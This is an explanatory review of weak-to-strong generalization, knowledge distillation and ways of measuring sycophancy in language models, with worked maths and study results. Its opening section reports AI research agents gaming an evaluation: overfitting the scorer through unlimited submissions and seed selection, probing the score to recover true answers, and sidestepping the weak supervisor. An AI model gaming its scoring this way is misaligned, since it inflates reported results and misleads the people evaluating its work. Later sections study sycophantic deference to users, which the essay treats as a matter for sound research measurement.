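In 2026 Anthropic had AI agents look for better ways to train a student on a weak supervisor's labels (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The supervisor had half a billion parameters (Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat) and the student had four billion (Qwen3-4B-Base). The main task was to pick the better of two chat responses. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

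The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the score of 0.97 may overstate how well their methods work. Some trained the same method from many random starting points, kept the run that scored best and built on it. Others found the true answers to individual questions by changing one prediction and checking whether the score went up.

The agents also found ways around the supervisor on two other tasks, which involved judging solutions to maths and programming problems. In maths, they used the most common answer to a problem, which was usually right. In programming, they ran the code, or worked out which model had written each solution and how often that model was right. A student trained this way could have a high PGR without learning anything from its supervisor. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the team detected and disqualified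 such entries.

Better evidence comes from applying methods found on the chat task to maths and programming, changing only their settings. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 in maths and 0.47 in programming, the latter about double what the human-tuned methods achieved. The second-best reached 0.75 in maths but made results worse in programming. Wen and colleagues explain that it relied heavily on the student's own untrained judgement, which was much weaker for code.

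### Estimating where the supervisor is wrong

One method from the search, *EM posterior*, estimates how likely each of the supervisor's labels is to be wrong. It reached a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task. *Trust Functions* (2026) likewise argues for trusting a weak supervisor's labels selectively instead of treating them all alike. "EM" stands for expectation–maximisation, a standard procedure that alternates between estimating hidden answers and re-estimating how the observed labels depend on them. The method works as follows:

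1. Before any training, ask the student which response is better, A or B, using several wordings and showing the responses in both orders. Its average preference gives a starting probability that A is better.
2. Record four features of each example: the supervisor's confidence, the student's average preference, how much that preference varied between versions of the question, and whether the student and supervisor agreed.
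3. From these features, estimate the chance that the supervisor picks A when A really is better, and the chance that it picks A when B is better. Choose the estimates that make the supervisor's actual labels as probable as possible, with the student's starting probabilities standing in for the missing true answers.
4. Combine the student's starting probability with the supervisor's label, and adjust how sharp the resulting probabilities are.
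5. Train the student on these probabilities, use its new predictions to re-estimate the supervisor's reliability, and recompute the labels. Do this twice.

Step 4 uses Bayes' rule. If p is the starting probability that A is better, t the chance that the supervisor picks A when A is better, and f the chance that it picks A when B is better, then

P(A is better, given that the supervisor picked A) = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

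Suppose the student gives A a 30% chance and the supervisor picks A. If the supervisor is reliable on this kind of example, with t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, the probability of A rises to 66% and the student trains on a label that favours A. If the supervisor is nearly guessing, with t = 0.6 and f = 0.5, the probability rises only to 34% and the label favours B.

The method depends on the student's untrained judgement being good. If the student and supervisor share a misconception, they agree, and the wrong label looks reliable. More data of the same kind wouldn't necessarily help. For students that are linear models, *Accuracy Is Not Value* constructs two situations with the same inputs and supervisor labels. Training on one supervisor's labels helps the student in the first situation and hurts it in the second, and no amount of unlabelled data is enough to tell the two apart.

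A weak starting judgement also limits the method. If the student has no preference, p is 0.5 and the formula becomes t / (t + f), which is above 50% whenever the supervisor picks A more often when A is better than when it isn't. The method can then make the supervisor's label less certain but can't overturn it.

Wen and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried EM posterior on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, with Anthropic's training data and systems. The model's initial preferences between responses were too weak to correct many labels, and the gain was 0.5 points, within the noise. They had asked the model only for a one-word choice and suspect that letting it reason first might work better. Anthropic's summary calls the method in this trial the agents' most effective, but the technical report identifies it as EM posterior. The trial therefore doesn't show how the method that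 scored 0.97 would have performed on Sonnet 4.

Another method from the search, *overlap density*, had a PGR of 0.75. It keeps the half of the examples whose labels best fit the student's internal features, for instance because similar examples have the same label. This can remove random errors, but it could easily keep systematic ones. A reviewer who rejects every program that uses recursion gives similar programs the same label, so the filter might rank those labels highly.

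### Would human supervisors give the same results?

Larger students copied fewer of a small model's errors. But larger models also tend to be better at predicting what people will say, so the trend could reverse with human supervisors. Burns and colleagues suggest checking their results by having third-graders supervise a strong model.

The experiments may also be too easy because the models had probably read human answers to many of the test questions or similar ones during pretraining. A model more capable than any person would sometimes have to report things that nobody has written down.

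To test whether students could improve without that advantage, the researchers used image models pretrained without category labels. An older image classifier, right 56.6% of the time, supervised two of them. The students reached 60.7% and 64.2%, for PGRs of 0.58 and 0.42. So a student can beat its supervisor without prior exposure to labels, although the supervisor here was a model, not a person.

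People could also avoid passing on some mistakes by labelling only the questions they find easy. Burns and colleagues tested a version of this with correct answers and found that large language models trained only on easy examples often did well on the full test. In chess, models trained on easy puzzles also improved on moderately harder ones, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better, and sometimes slightly worse, than the same models without puzzle training.

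## Why does a student drop some of its teacher's errors and keep others?

The weak-to-strong students corrected some of their supervisor's mistakes and repeated others. Researchers had already encountered this puzzle in distillation, where a student that matched its teacher perfectly would copy every error.

### Students that could match their teacher but did not

In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues separated a student's accuracy from its *fidelity*, which is how closely it matches its teacher. They measured fidelity mainly by how often the two agreed on test items. In several experiments they gave the student the same architecture as its teacher, so a perfect match was possible.

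On handwritten digits, the student did match its teacher almost exactly. The teacher had trained on only 200 images and was right about 85% of the time. The student learned from the teacher's outputs on up to several hundred thousand images and agreed with it on more than 99% of test images. Since the teacher was wrong on about 15% of images, the student must have repeated at least 14 of every 15 errors, and it was no more accurate than the teacher.

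The result was different for a larger network that sorted small photos into 100 categories. The student agreed with its teacher on less than 80% of test photos, even after the researchers added many artificial images to the training set. With a small training set, the student was more accurate than its teacher. Adding images raised agreement but lowered the student's accuracy, so the student had been more accurate because it copied its teacher imperfectly.

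Stanton and colleagues mainly blame the training procedure, which fails to find weights that would make the student match its teacher. In a simpler version of the experiment, the student agreed with its teacher on only 79% of its own training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000. The researchers then started the student from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. Agreement rose to nearly 100% when the teacher's weights made up at least 37.5% of the mixture, but training settled on a worse solution when they made up 25% or less.

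### When copying the teacher helps

Copying the teacher was more useful when the teacher combined three networks and was clearly more accurate than a single network. In that case, the student's accuracy rose slightly as its agreement with the teacher increased.

*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (Lanzillotta, Sarnthein et al., 2025) found a similar benefit when the student has little data. The students had between 2% and 100% as much data as the teacher. On the 100-category photos, a student with a tenth of the data was right 35% of the time if it learned from true labels and 61% if it learned from the teacher. With all the data, the figures were 74% and 77%. Across dataset sizes, the students that gained most from having a teacher also had the largest increases in agreement with it, although agreement never reached 100%.

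*On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) found little connection in language models between how well a student performs and how closely it agrees with its teacher. Its students had 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and were trained on 19 tasks. On the six maths tasks, the correlation between performance and agreement ranged from −0.09 to −0.63, and only two of these negative correlations were statistically significant. None was significant on the eight commonsense tasks. Students whose written reasoning resembled the teacher's did no better. The students still depended on the teacher, though. Adding heavy random noise to the teacher's outputs cut one small student's maths score from 56% to 6%.

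These findings are compatible, because extra agreement raises accuracy only on questions the teacher gets right. A student with little data would get many of those questions wrong on its own, so most of what it copies is an improvement. A student that could match its teacher without help has less to gain and still picks up the errors. Ramesh and colleagues also pooled students of very different sizes, and the smallest improved most from distillation, which could hide a connection that exists among students of the same size.

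### Errors that are costly to copy

Imperfect training explains why a student doesn't match its teacher, but not why it would copy the teacher's right answers more reliably than the teacher's errors. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) argue in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a student drops an error when copying it would force the student to contradict other labels.

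Lang and colleagues describe a teacher that labels reviews containing "incredible" as positive and those containing "horrible" as negative, and leaves the rest unlabeled. A student can improve on this teacher by recognizing that "an incredible waste of time" is negative, which they call *pseudolabel correction*. It can also learn to judge reviews that contain neither word, which they call *coverage expansion*.

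The argument relies on *neighbours*, which are inputs that should get the same answer, such as paraphrases of the same review. Suppose a teacher labels 1,000 positive reviews, 800 of them correctly, and the student always gives neighbours the same answer. If the student copies the teacher's error on one review, it will also be wrong about that review's neighbours, including any that the teacher labelled correctly.

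Suppose also that the wrongly labelled reviews have many correctly labelled neighbours. Specifically, the neighbours of any share u of the 200 wrong ones include at least a share u/2 of the 800 right ones. A student that copies a share u of the errors then contradicts at least this many labels:

200(1 − u) + 800 × u/2 = 200 + 200u

A student that answers every review correctly contradicts 200 of its teacher's labels, fewer than the 400 or more it would contradict by copying every error. The student therefore fits the labels best by copying none of the errors, even though nobody has told it which labels are wrong.

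Similar examples don't help a student drop a wrong label when their labels are wrong too. Suppose a reviewer rejects every program that uses recursion. If the student's features make recursive programs similar mainly to one another, it can copy this rule without contradicting the reviewer's other labels. But if they make a recursive program look almost the same as a version rewritten with a loop, copying the rule means also rejecting programs that the reviewer accepted.

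Coverage expansion works the same way. A student that misclassifies an unlabelled review will also misclassify its labelled neighbours, and training penalises that. But a student that only counts words can give all its weight to "incredible" and "horrible", match every label and still be unable to classify the other reviews. Lang and colleagues found that a simple classifier using a pretrained language model's features improved on the two rules and did reasonably well on unlabelled reviews. Their theory only requires the student to treat most pairs of neighbours alike. They also found evidence that real data has enough suitable neighbours, though they describe those experiments as limited in scope.

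### The misfit triangle

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) calculates how much a student should improve on its teacher when the answers are numbers and the error is the average squared difference. Under certain assumptions, the improvement is at least as large as the *misfit*, the student's remaining distance from its teacher's labels.

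Suppose two versions of an essay differ by a few words and both deserve a 6, but the teacher gives them 9 and 5. The student's features are the same for both versions, so it must give them the same score. The closest match to the teacher's scores is 7 for both.

| | First version | Second version | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 6 | 6 | – |
| Teacher | 9 | 5 | (3² + 1²) / 2 = 5 |
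| Student | 7 | 7 | (1² + 1²) / 2 = 1 |

The student's misfit is (2² + 2²) / 2 = 4, which is also its gain over the teacher.

To see why, plot the first version's score across a sheet of graph paper and the second version's score up it. The student's possible answers form a diagonal line through (1, 1), (2, 2) and so on. The truth, (6, 6), is on that line, and the teacher's answer, (9, 5), is below it. Training moves the student to the nearest point on the line, (7, 7), where a perpendicular from the teacher's answer meets it. The three points form a triangle with its right angle at the student, so Pythagoras's theorem gives

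teacher's error = student's error + misfit

The student kept only the part of the error it could express. It scored both versions one point too high but dropped the difference between them.

With more questions, the diagonal line becomes a larger set of possible answers. The proof requires this set to be *convex*, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it. Let y, t and s be the lists of true answers, teacher's answers and student's answers. Then

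|t − y|² = |t − s|² + |s − y|² + 2(t − s)·(s − y)

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The student is already as close to the teacher as it can get, so a small step towards the truth can't bring it any closer. The angle at the student is therefore at least 90 degrees, and the last term can't be negative. Dividing by the number of questions shows that the gain is at least the misfit.

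The result can fail if the student can't express the truth. If 9 and 5 had been the correct scores, the student would still have answered 7 and 7 with a misfit of 4, but its error would have been 4 points higher than the teacher's. Charikar and colleagues saw the same reversal when they swapped the roles of their weak and strong models: the misfit then matched the student's loss of accuracy. The teacher's labels and the student's answers are the same in both essay cases, so we can't tell from them which case applies, much as in the two situations from *Accuracy Is Not Value*.

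Another assumption fails because a set of definite yes/no answers isn't convex. In the example with 1,000 questions, the student disagreed with its supervisor on 10% of them but was only 5 percentage points more accurate, because some of its disagreements were new errors.

The theorem also assumes that the student finds the best possible fit across all inputs, not just those it trained on. Charikar and colleagues add a margin of error for limited data, but halving that margin takes about 16 times as many labels.

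In their simulations, the gain was almost exactly equal to the misfit. They also used the result to choose among eight teachers for a model that predicts properties of molecules. The student's error should be at most the teacher's error minus the misfit, so they picked the teacher with the lowest limit. This gave the most accurate student on two datasets and the fourth most accurate on a third. On one dataset, the calculated limit was below zero for four of the eight teachers. A squared error can't be negative, so the margins of error were clearly large. The method also requires the teacher's true error, which researchers can't calculate without some correct answers.

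### Predicting the result from the models' features

Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, use the internal features of the teacher and the student to predict which teacher will produce the best student. Their method doesn't need the true answers.

In the paper's worked example, the true answer y has mean 0 and variance 1. The teacher has a noisy feature, 60% of whose variance comes from y, so its best prediction is 0.6y plus some noise. Its mean squared error is 0.40, of which 0.16 comes from predicting 0.6y instead of y and 0.24 comes from the noise. The student has a feature that contains y exactly. When trained on the teacher's answers, it learns to predict 0.6y, because the noise is unrelated to y. The student therefore keeps the 0.16 of error from predicting 0.6y but drops the 0.24 from the noise.

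The student in this case also has thousands of random features, which it can use to match the teacher's training labels almost perfectly, noise included. These matches do no harm because they don't carry over to new inputs, which researchers call *benign overfitting*. Lang and colleagues explain corrections by the student's failure to fit wrong labels, but this student fits them and still gives better answers than the teacher on new examples. Researchers should measure misfit on new data, since on the training data it would be close to zero here.

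*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds a similar pattern in linear models. The student copies what the teacher has learned well and filters out much of the teacher's noise, but it can't recover information missing from the teacher's features, even if its own features contain it.

Xue and colleagues express this in a general formula. Let Pₜ keep the part of a list of answers that the teacher can express using features that carry over to new data, and let Pₛ do the same for the student. The average squared difference between the student's predictions and those of the ceiling model is then approximately

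|Pₛ(y − Pₜy)|² / n

where n is the number of examples. Pₜy is the part of the truth that the teacher can learn, and y − Pₜy is the part it misses. Applying Pₛ leaves whatever the student could have learned from true answers but will now miss as well. To avoid using y, the researchers calculate how large this loss could be for any set of true answers of the same overall size. That depends only on the two models' features.

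They tested this predictor by keeping the student fixed and changing its teacher:

| Student | Teachers | Tasks | Part of the student trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolBERT, a model of molecules | 150 small models | Three molecular properties | Final layer |
| NV-Embed-v2, which turns text into lists of numbers | 22 models of the same kind | Two sets of moral judgements | Final layer |
| Qwen-7B, a language model | 28 smaller language models | Science questions, product reviews, reading comprehension | Whole model |

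The predicted loss correlated strongly with the student's actual error on all eight datasets. In the third experiment, it still predicted the student's error among the smaller teachers, where the teacher's size did not predict it well.

The predictor ranks teachers but doesn't predict how accurate the student will be or which errors it will copy. Researchers also have to decide which features to count and how much to adjust for limits on the student's fit, and choosing well may require some true answers. More basically, the method requires reading the teacher's internal features, which isn't possible when the teacher is a person.

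### Does enough data lead to imitation?

In most of these explanations, the student drops errors that it can't express or hasn't yet learned. A stronger student with more data should have fewer such limits, and so keep more of its teacher's errors, a concern that Bayes' rule makes precise.

Suppose a student considers two explanations for the labels of a teacher who is wrong 10% of the time. One is that the labels are true answers with random slips. The other is a rule that reproduces the teacher's judgements exactly, including the errors. The rule predicts every label with certainty, while the first explanation gives each right label a probability of 0.9 and each wrong one 0.1. Ten labels with one error therefore shift the odds towards the rule by a factor of

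1 / (0.9⁹ × 0.1) ≈ 26

Even if the student started with odds of a billion to one against the rule, it would favour the rule after 70 labels. This is close to Yudkowsky's concern about powerful learners modelling the person who gave the labels.

The calculation assumes that the student can consider the teacher's exact rule as a possible explanation. Even a larger model can't necessarily reproduce every quirk of a smaller one. The calculation also assumes ideal learning, but Stanton and colleagues found that ordinary training can fail to find a perfect match even when one exists. Their digit experiment shows that a student can imitate its teacher almost completely, at least when the two have the same design and the student has plenty of labels.

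Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, worked out how the number of labels affects the student in linear regression. Teacher and student use the same kind of model and the same training method, and the student trains until it fits its labels completely. With too few labels, the student learns too little of what the teacher knows, and with too many it also inherits the teacher's noise. Once there are as many labels as parameters, it reproduces the teacher exactly and so can't beat it. Below that point, the student may beat its teacher at every number of labels, within one range, or within two separate ranges, depending on the noise and on how the inputs vary.

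More labels aren't always harmful. Zeinalpour and Najafi also studied students with more features than their teachers. When labels were scarcer than features, the student again improved on its teacher only within a limited range of labels. When features were scarcer than labels, the student needed a minimum number of features to beat its teacher, but more labels helped. The limited set of features filtered out the teacher's errors, and more data didn't change that.

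Similar declines occur in more realistic models. Zeinalpour and Najafi report that Busbridge and colleagues (2025) found that language models eventually overfit to their teacher as the number of teacher-labelled examples grows, which pushes the gain towards zero even when the student is much more capable. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studied a small neural network taught by a simpler one. With abundant data, the student corrected wrong labels early in training, but further training could make it less accurate. Burns and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall in large language models.

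A stronger student can therefore copy fewer of its teacher's errors or more of them. Better features can make it harder to copy the errors without contradicting the teacher's correct labels, while greater capacity lets the student learn those errors as exceptions.

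## How is deference to a user told apart from a justified change of mind?

Copied errors are easier to measure when the supervisor is a user stating an opinion in a conversation. Researchers don't need a separate ceiling model for comparison, because they can ask the same model the same question without the opinion.

### Asking the same question three times

The basic test puts each question to the model in three separate conversations. In one the user gives no opinion, in another the user asserts a wrong answer, and in another the right one. Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes/no questions this way:

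| | Of the 800 questions it gets right alone | Of the 200 it gets wrong alone | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opinion | 800 right | 0 right | 80% |
| User asserts the wrong answer | 640 right | 4 right | 64.4% |
| User asserts the right answer | 792 right | 120 right | 91.2% |

The user talked the model out of 160 of its 800 right answers, a *harmful switching rate* of 20%, and 120 of its 200 wrong answers, a *helpful switching rate* of 60%.

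Neither rate means much without the other, because both are 100% for a model that always adopts the user's answer and 0% for one that ignores users. The model in the example switches three times as often when the user is right, but this doesn't prove that it switches because the correction is good. It was probably less confident in the answers it got wrong, which would make it more likely to change them whether or not the user's suggestion was correct.

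Whether this much switching is harmful depends on how often users are right. If they are right 70% of the time, on easy and hard questions alike, the model's accuracy is 0.7 × 91.2% + 0.3 × 64.4%, or about 83%, compared with 80% on its own. If they are right half the time, its accuracy falls to 78%. The model breaks even when users are right about 58% of the time. A test in which the user is always wrong can't show whether switching helps overall, because any model that gives users' answers some weight will lose accuracy on it.

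Evaluators also need the no-opinion condition to interpret the error imitation rate. When the user asserts the wrong answer to all 1,000 questions, the model repeats 356 of those errors, or 35.6%. It makes 200 of them when the user states no opinion, so the excess is 15.6 percentage points. Some switches may also be due to chance, since many models vary their answers to a repeated question. Evaluators can estimate how many by asking each question twice with no user opinion.

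### Sycophantic and genuine agreement

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, classify each response by whether the model agrees with the user's claim and whether its answer is right:

| | Model's answer is right | Model's answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user | Genuine agreement | Sycophantic agreement |
| Disagrees with the user | Correct disagreement | Incorrect disagreement |

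If the user believes that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model also answers 5, that is sycophantic agreement. Praise such as "You are brilliant" is recorded separately because it can accompany a right or a wrong answer.

The researchers included only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. Otherwise, a model that agreed with a user's wrong subtraction because it had made the same error on its own would look sycophantic. The questions were simple sums and facts, and half of the users' claims were true. On the sums, Qwen3-30B-Instruct agreed with nearly every true claim and almost no false ones, so the researchers had to alter its activations to make it sycophantic. They found that the activations distinguish sycophantic agreement from genuine agreement even when the answers look identical.

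A model that agrees with everything would show "genuine" agreement on every true claim, because the label depends on the result regardless of why the model agreed. The label is therefore informative only alongside the model's responses to false claims.

The filter also drops every question the model gets wrong on its own, and these are the cases where a change of mind would be most useful. Among the remaining questions, it treats a model that is 55% sure of its answer the same as one that is 99% sure, although an opposing opinion should sway the first much more.

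### How far should an opinion move a model?

Suppose a model is 80% sure that the answer to a question is "yes". A user who is right 70% of the time on such questions says "no". If the true answer is "yes", there is a 30% chance that this user says "no", and if it is "no", a 70% chance. Bayes' rule gives

P(yes, given that the user says no) = (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

The model should become less confident, falling from 80% to about 63%, but it should still answer "yes". How far it should fall depends on how reliable the user is:

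| How often the user is right | Model's confidence in "yes" after the user says "no" |
|---|---|
| 50% | 80% |
| 60% | 73% |
| 70% | 63% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 31% |

On a yes/no question, the model should change its answer only when the user's reliability exceeds the model's confidence. If the model is 60% confident in "yes" and a user who is right 70% of the time says "no", its confidence in "yes" should fall to 39%, and switching to "no" is correct reasoning. The switch would still produce a wrong answer in 39% of such cases, and the basic test would count each of those as harmful.

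Switching rate also misses deference that lowers a model's confidence without changing its answer. A model whose confidence in "yes" falls from 80% to 51% has given the user's view far too much weight, but it still answers "yes", so its switching rate is zero.

The calculation assumes that the user's errors are unrelated to the model's. If both relied on the same misleading article, the user's opinion should count for less. A user who says "no" again without a new reason adds little or no evidence. If the model treated the repetition as a second independent opinion, its confidence in its answer would fall from 63% to 42%, and it would switch. That would be the right response if a second person, also right 70% of the time, had reached the same view independently.

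In practice, researchers rarely know how reliable a user is, and the model rarely has that information. On many questions, the researchers don't know the true answer either.

### Comparing opposite suggestions

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, avoid the need for a true answer by pushing the model in both directions. They add a suggestion to each question, such as "I think maybe it's A", and then ask again with the opposite suggestion. The facts in the prompt stay the same. For a yes/no question, the score is

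S = log₁₀ [(P(yes | user suggests yes) + τ) / (P(yes | user suggests no) + τ)]

Each P is the share of questions on which the model answers "yes", and τ, set to one millionth, prevents division by zero. If the model says "yes" 60% of the time when the user suggests "yes" and 30% of the time when the user suggests "no", the ratio is 2 and S is 0.30. A score of 0 means the direction of the suggestion makes no difference overall, and a negative score means the model tends to move away from the user's view.

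They tested six models on 500 items from each of three datasets, allowing only one-word answers:

| Question | Lowest average S | Highest average S |
|---|---|---|
| Was the author of this Reddit post in the wrong? | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.13 | Mistral Large 3, 0.52 |
| Which of these two responses is better? | Claude Opus 4.6, 0.25 | Mistral Large 3, 1.35 |
| A contested debate question, such as whether video games make children smarter | Claude Haiku 4.5, −0.06 | Gemma 3 4B, 0.66 |

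Scores generally rose as the user sounded more certain, and commands had the most consistent effect. On the debate questions, however, Claude Haiku 4.5's scores fell. Its average score was −0.35 when the user sounded certain, so it said "yes" more than twice as often when the user suggested "no" as when the user suggested "yes".

The logarithm makes some scores hard to interpret. Mistral Large 3 scored 5.97 on the comparison of responses when a user who sounded certain gave it commands. With 500 items, choosing response A even once against the user's suggestion would have limited the score to about 2.7. The model must therefore have followed every suggestion to avoid A, so the exact score depends mostly on the choice of τ. The score also depends on which answer the researchers count. In the earlier example, counting "no" instead of "yes" gives 0.24 instead of 0.30, because the model says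 "no" 70% of the time when the user suggests "no" and 40% when the user suggests "yes".

A score of 0 isn't necessarily rational, either. Suppose a model is 60% sure the answer is "yes" and the user is right 70% of the time. The model's confidence in "yes" should rise to 78% if the user says "yes" and fall to 39% if the user says "no". A perfectly Bayesian model would therefore give opposite answers in the two cases and get a high score. If it had started out 80% sure, it would have said "yes" both times and scored 0. So the score partly reflects how many questions in the dataset the model is unsure about.

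Bhalla and Gligorić treat a model's response to a user saying "I'm certain" as a response to social pressure, because the words add no new content. That is reasonable for a stranger's view on video games. But people who are certain may be right more often than people who are guessing, and someone who posts about a quarrel on Reddit may know things about it that the post leaves out.

The researchers also tried to lower the scores on the debate questions. Telling models not to be sycophantic helped some and made others worse. Showing them ten worked examples, each covering what the answer would be if the suggestion were reversed, brought most scores close to 0. Llama 4 Scout's score fell from 0.97 to 0.07 when the user sounded moderately certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 already resisted users, and its score fell further below 0.

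### Does it matter whose opinion it is?

If an opinion is useful evidence, it should be useful when somebody other than the user holds it. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, therefore ask a model for a probability under three conditions. The prompt contains no opinion, or says that a named third party believes a certain outcome will occur, or says "I believe" in place of the name. The difference between the last two is the effect of the opinion being the user's:

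user effect = log [p(user) / (1 − p(user))] − log [p(third party) / (1 − p(third party))]

Here p is the probability the model gives under each condition, and p / (1 − p) is the odds. Using log-odds keeps changes near 0% and 100% from looking too small. If the model's probability is 68% after a third party's opinion and 75% after the user's, the user effect is 0.34.

The tasks were to predict how a conversation would end, judge whether an action was moral, and judge whether behaviour was acceptable in a particular culture. The average changes in log-odds were as follows:

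| Model | Third party's opinion compared with none | User's opinion compared with a third party's |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |

Starting from 50%, a change of 0.08 leads to 52%, a change of 0.32 to 58%, and a change of 1.16 to 76%. The user effect was statistically significant for all six models. For GPT-4o mini, though, four fifths of the total change of 0.40 also occurred when the opinion belonged to a third party. A test without the third party would have counted the whole change as sycophancy. The two small Llama models shifted toward an opinion only when it was the user's, and a third party's opinion had no effect or moved them slightly the other way. That pattern is much harder to defend as a response to evidence.

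The comparison assumes that the user and the third party deserve equal trust. A user may have first-hand knowledge that a stranger lacks, which would justify a somewhat larger shift toward the user's view. The comparison can also understate sycophancy. Atwell and colleagues point out that mentioning only one outside opinion may hint that the user shares it, so some sycophancy could already be present in the third-party condition.

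### Checking a model against its own probabilities

Atwell and colleagues' second measure asks whether the user's opinion moves the model away from what its other answers imply. Suppose the question is whether a certain gesture is polite, and the evidence is the country where it takes place. The researchers ask the model for three probabilities:

- that the gesture is polite, before learning the country, say 0.5;
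- that the country would be this one if the gesture is polite, say 0.6;
- that the country would be this one if the gesture is not polite, say 0.2.

Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the model should state once it learns the country:

(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.75

Suppose the model gives 0.65. It has *under-updated*, or moved less than its own probabilities imply, and its error is 0.10. If the user then says that the gesture is polite and the model rises to 0.74, the error shrinks to 0.01. The model looks more rational, but only because deference happened to offset its under-updating. If the model had instead started at 0.85 and risen to 0.92, its error would have grown from 0.10 to 0.17.

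In the experiments, GPT-4o mini's typical error fell by 0.10 when it had under-updated and then moved towards the user, but rose by 0.10 when it had over-updated and then did the same. Over all the questions, the error changed by only −0.01 because these two effects nearly cancelled out. The rise is partly a matter of definition, because an estimate that is already too high must end up further from the correct one if it goes higher. The experiments could therefore measure the size of the rise, but they couldn't have shown a fall in these cases.

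This measure gives the user's opinion no weight as evidence, because the target of 0.75 depends only on the country. By the same standard, the model in the 80/70 example should have stayed at 80%, and its justified fall to 63% would count as an error of 17 percentage points. The measure is therefore more useful alongside the comparison with a third party.

It also relies on probabilities that aren't very consistent with each other. Even with no opinion in the prompt, the six models' answers typically differed by about 0.3 from what Bayes' rule gives using their own probabilities. A model with false beliefs about a culture can also update them perfectly, so consistency doesn't show that its answers are true.

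Atwell and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B on the answers that best matched its own Bayesian calculations. The user effect fell from 1.16 to 0.12, while the effect of a third party's opinion rose from −0.04 to 0.66. The model had mostly stopped favouring the user over other people, but its answers still shifted a lot when anyone offered an opinion. A second training method, which rewarded the more consistent of two candidate answers, reduced the user effect less, to 0.41, but reduced the total shift slightly more.

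### When the standard is other people's judgement

People often ask chatbots for advice about quarrels, relationships and other matters with no agreed answer. Cheng and colleagues' ELEPHANT benchmark (2025) tests for *social sycophancy* in such conversations, meaning that a model protects the user's self-image too much. Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, use three of its datasets:

| Dataset | What counts as sycophantic |
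|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for personal advice | A GPT-4-based judge decides that the response endorses the user's view of the situation |
| Reddit posts whose authors the community judged to be in the wrong | The model says that the author was not in the wrong |
| 3,777 statements that contain an unsupported assumption | The model agrees with the statement |

For the Reddit posts, the score compares a model's judgments with a crowd's. The commenters have read only one side of a quarrel, and they may be harsher than most people. If a model finds no fault with 60% of the posters whom the crowd blamed, it is more lenient towards them than the crowd was, but this doesn't show that it is wrong 60% of the time.

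It also doesn't show that the model is deferring to anyone. The crowd blamed the author of every post in this dataset, so a model that never blames anybody scores 100%. Adding posts whose authors the crowd cleared would help. A model that clears 60% of the blamed authors and 95% of the others can at least tell the two groups apart, while a model that clears 60% of both gives verdicts unrelated to the crowd's.

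SWAY used similar Reddit posts but measured whether a model's verdict changes when the post's author suggests one. A lenient model that never changes its verdict would have a high rate on ELEPHANT's posts and a SWAY score of 0. A harsh model that switches to the author's view whenever the author protests could show the opposite pattern.

The advice dataset adds another supervisor, the GPT-4-based judge. Huang and colleagues checked 500 of its labels by hand and agreed with 86.4% of them (Cohen's kappa 0.73). If the judge tends to overlook certain kinds of flattery, the sycophancy rate will not fully count them.

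### Changing the words around the same question

Huang and colleagues tested whether a model's verdict survives a change in how the user presents the same situation. Each item has eight versions. One is neutral, six add a line that makes the user sound confident, hesitant, distressed, eager for reassurance, backed by other people or open to the opposite view, and the last instructs the model to judge independently. They label each response 1 if it is sycophantic and 0 if it isn't, then average the difference between labels over all 28 pairs of versions. If m of the eight responses are sycophantic, the result is

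sensitivity = m(8 − m) / 28

A model that gives the same kind of response to all eight versions scores 0, even if all eight responses are sycophantic. The maximum is 16/28, or 0.57, when the responses split evenly.

Across nine open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, requests for reassurance and signs of distress often made responses more sycophantic, while presenting the opposite view or asking for independent judgement tended to make them less so. A model's sycophancy under the neutral version was a poor predictor of how much changes in wording affected it. Some models endorsed the user on the advice questions whatever the wording, and several changed their answers much more on the statements with unsupported assumptions.

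Lower sensitivity isn't always better. A model that endorses the user in the first seven versions but complies when the eighth asks it to judge independently has a sensitivity of 7/28, or 0.25, while a model that ignores the instruction and endorses the user again gets the best possible score, 0. The direction of each change matters as much as the total, which is why Huang and colleagues also report the effect of particular cues.

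A single word can make a large difference to a model's answer. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as choosing between two names for a cat. The wordings included a neutral question, "Is Luna the better choice?", and variants such as "Luna is the better choice, right?" and "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" Parikh tested both options in each decision so that a model's preference for one option would cancel out. Only "yes" or "no" was accepted as an answer.

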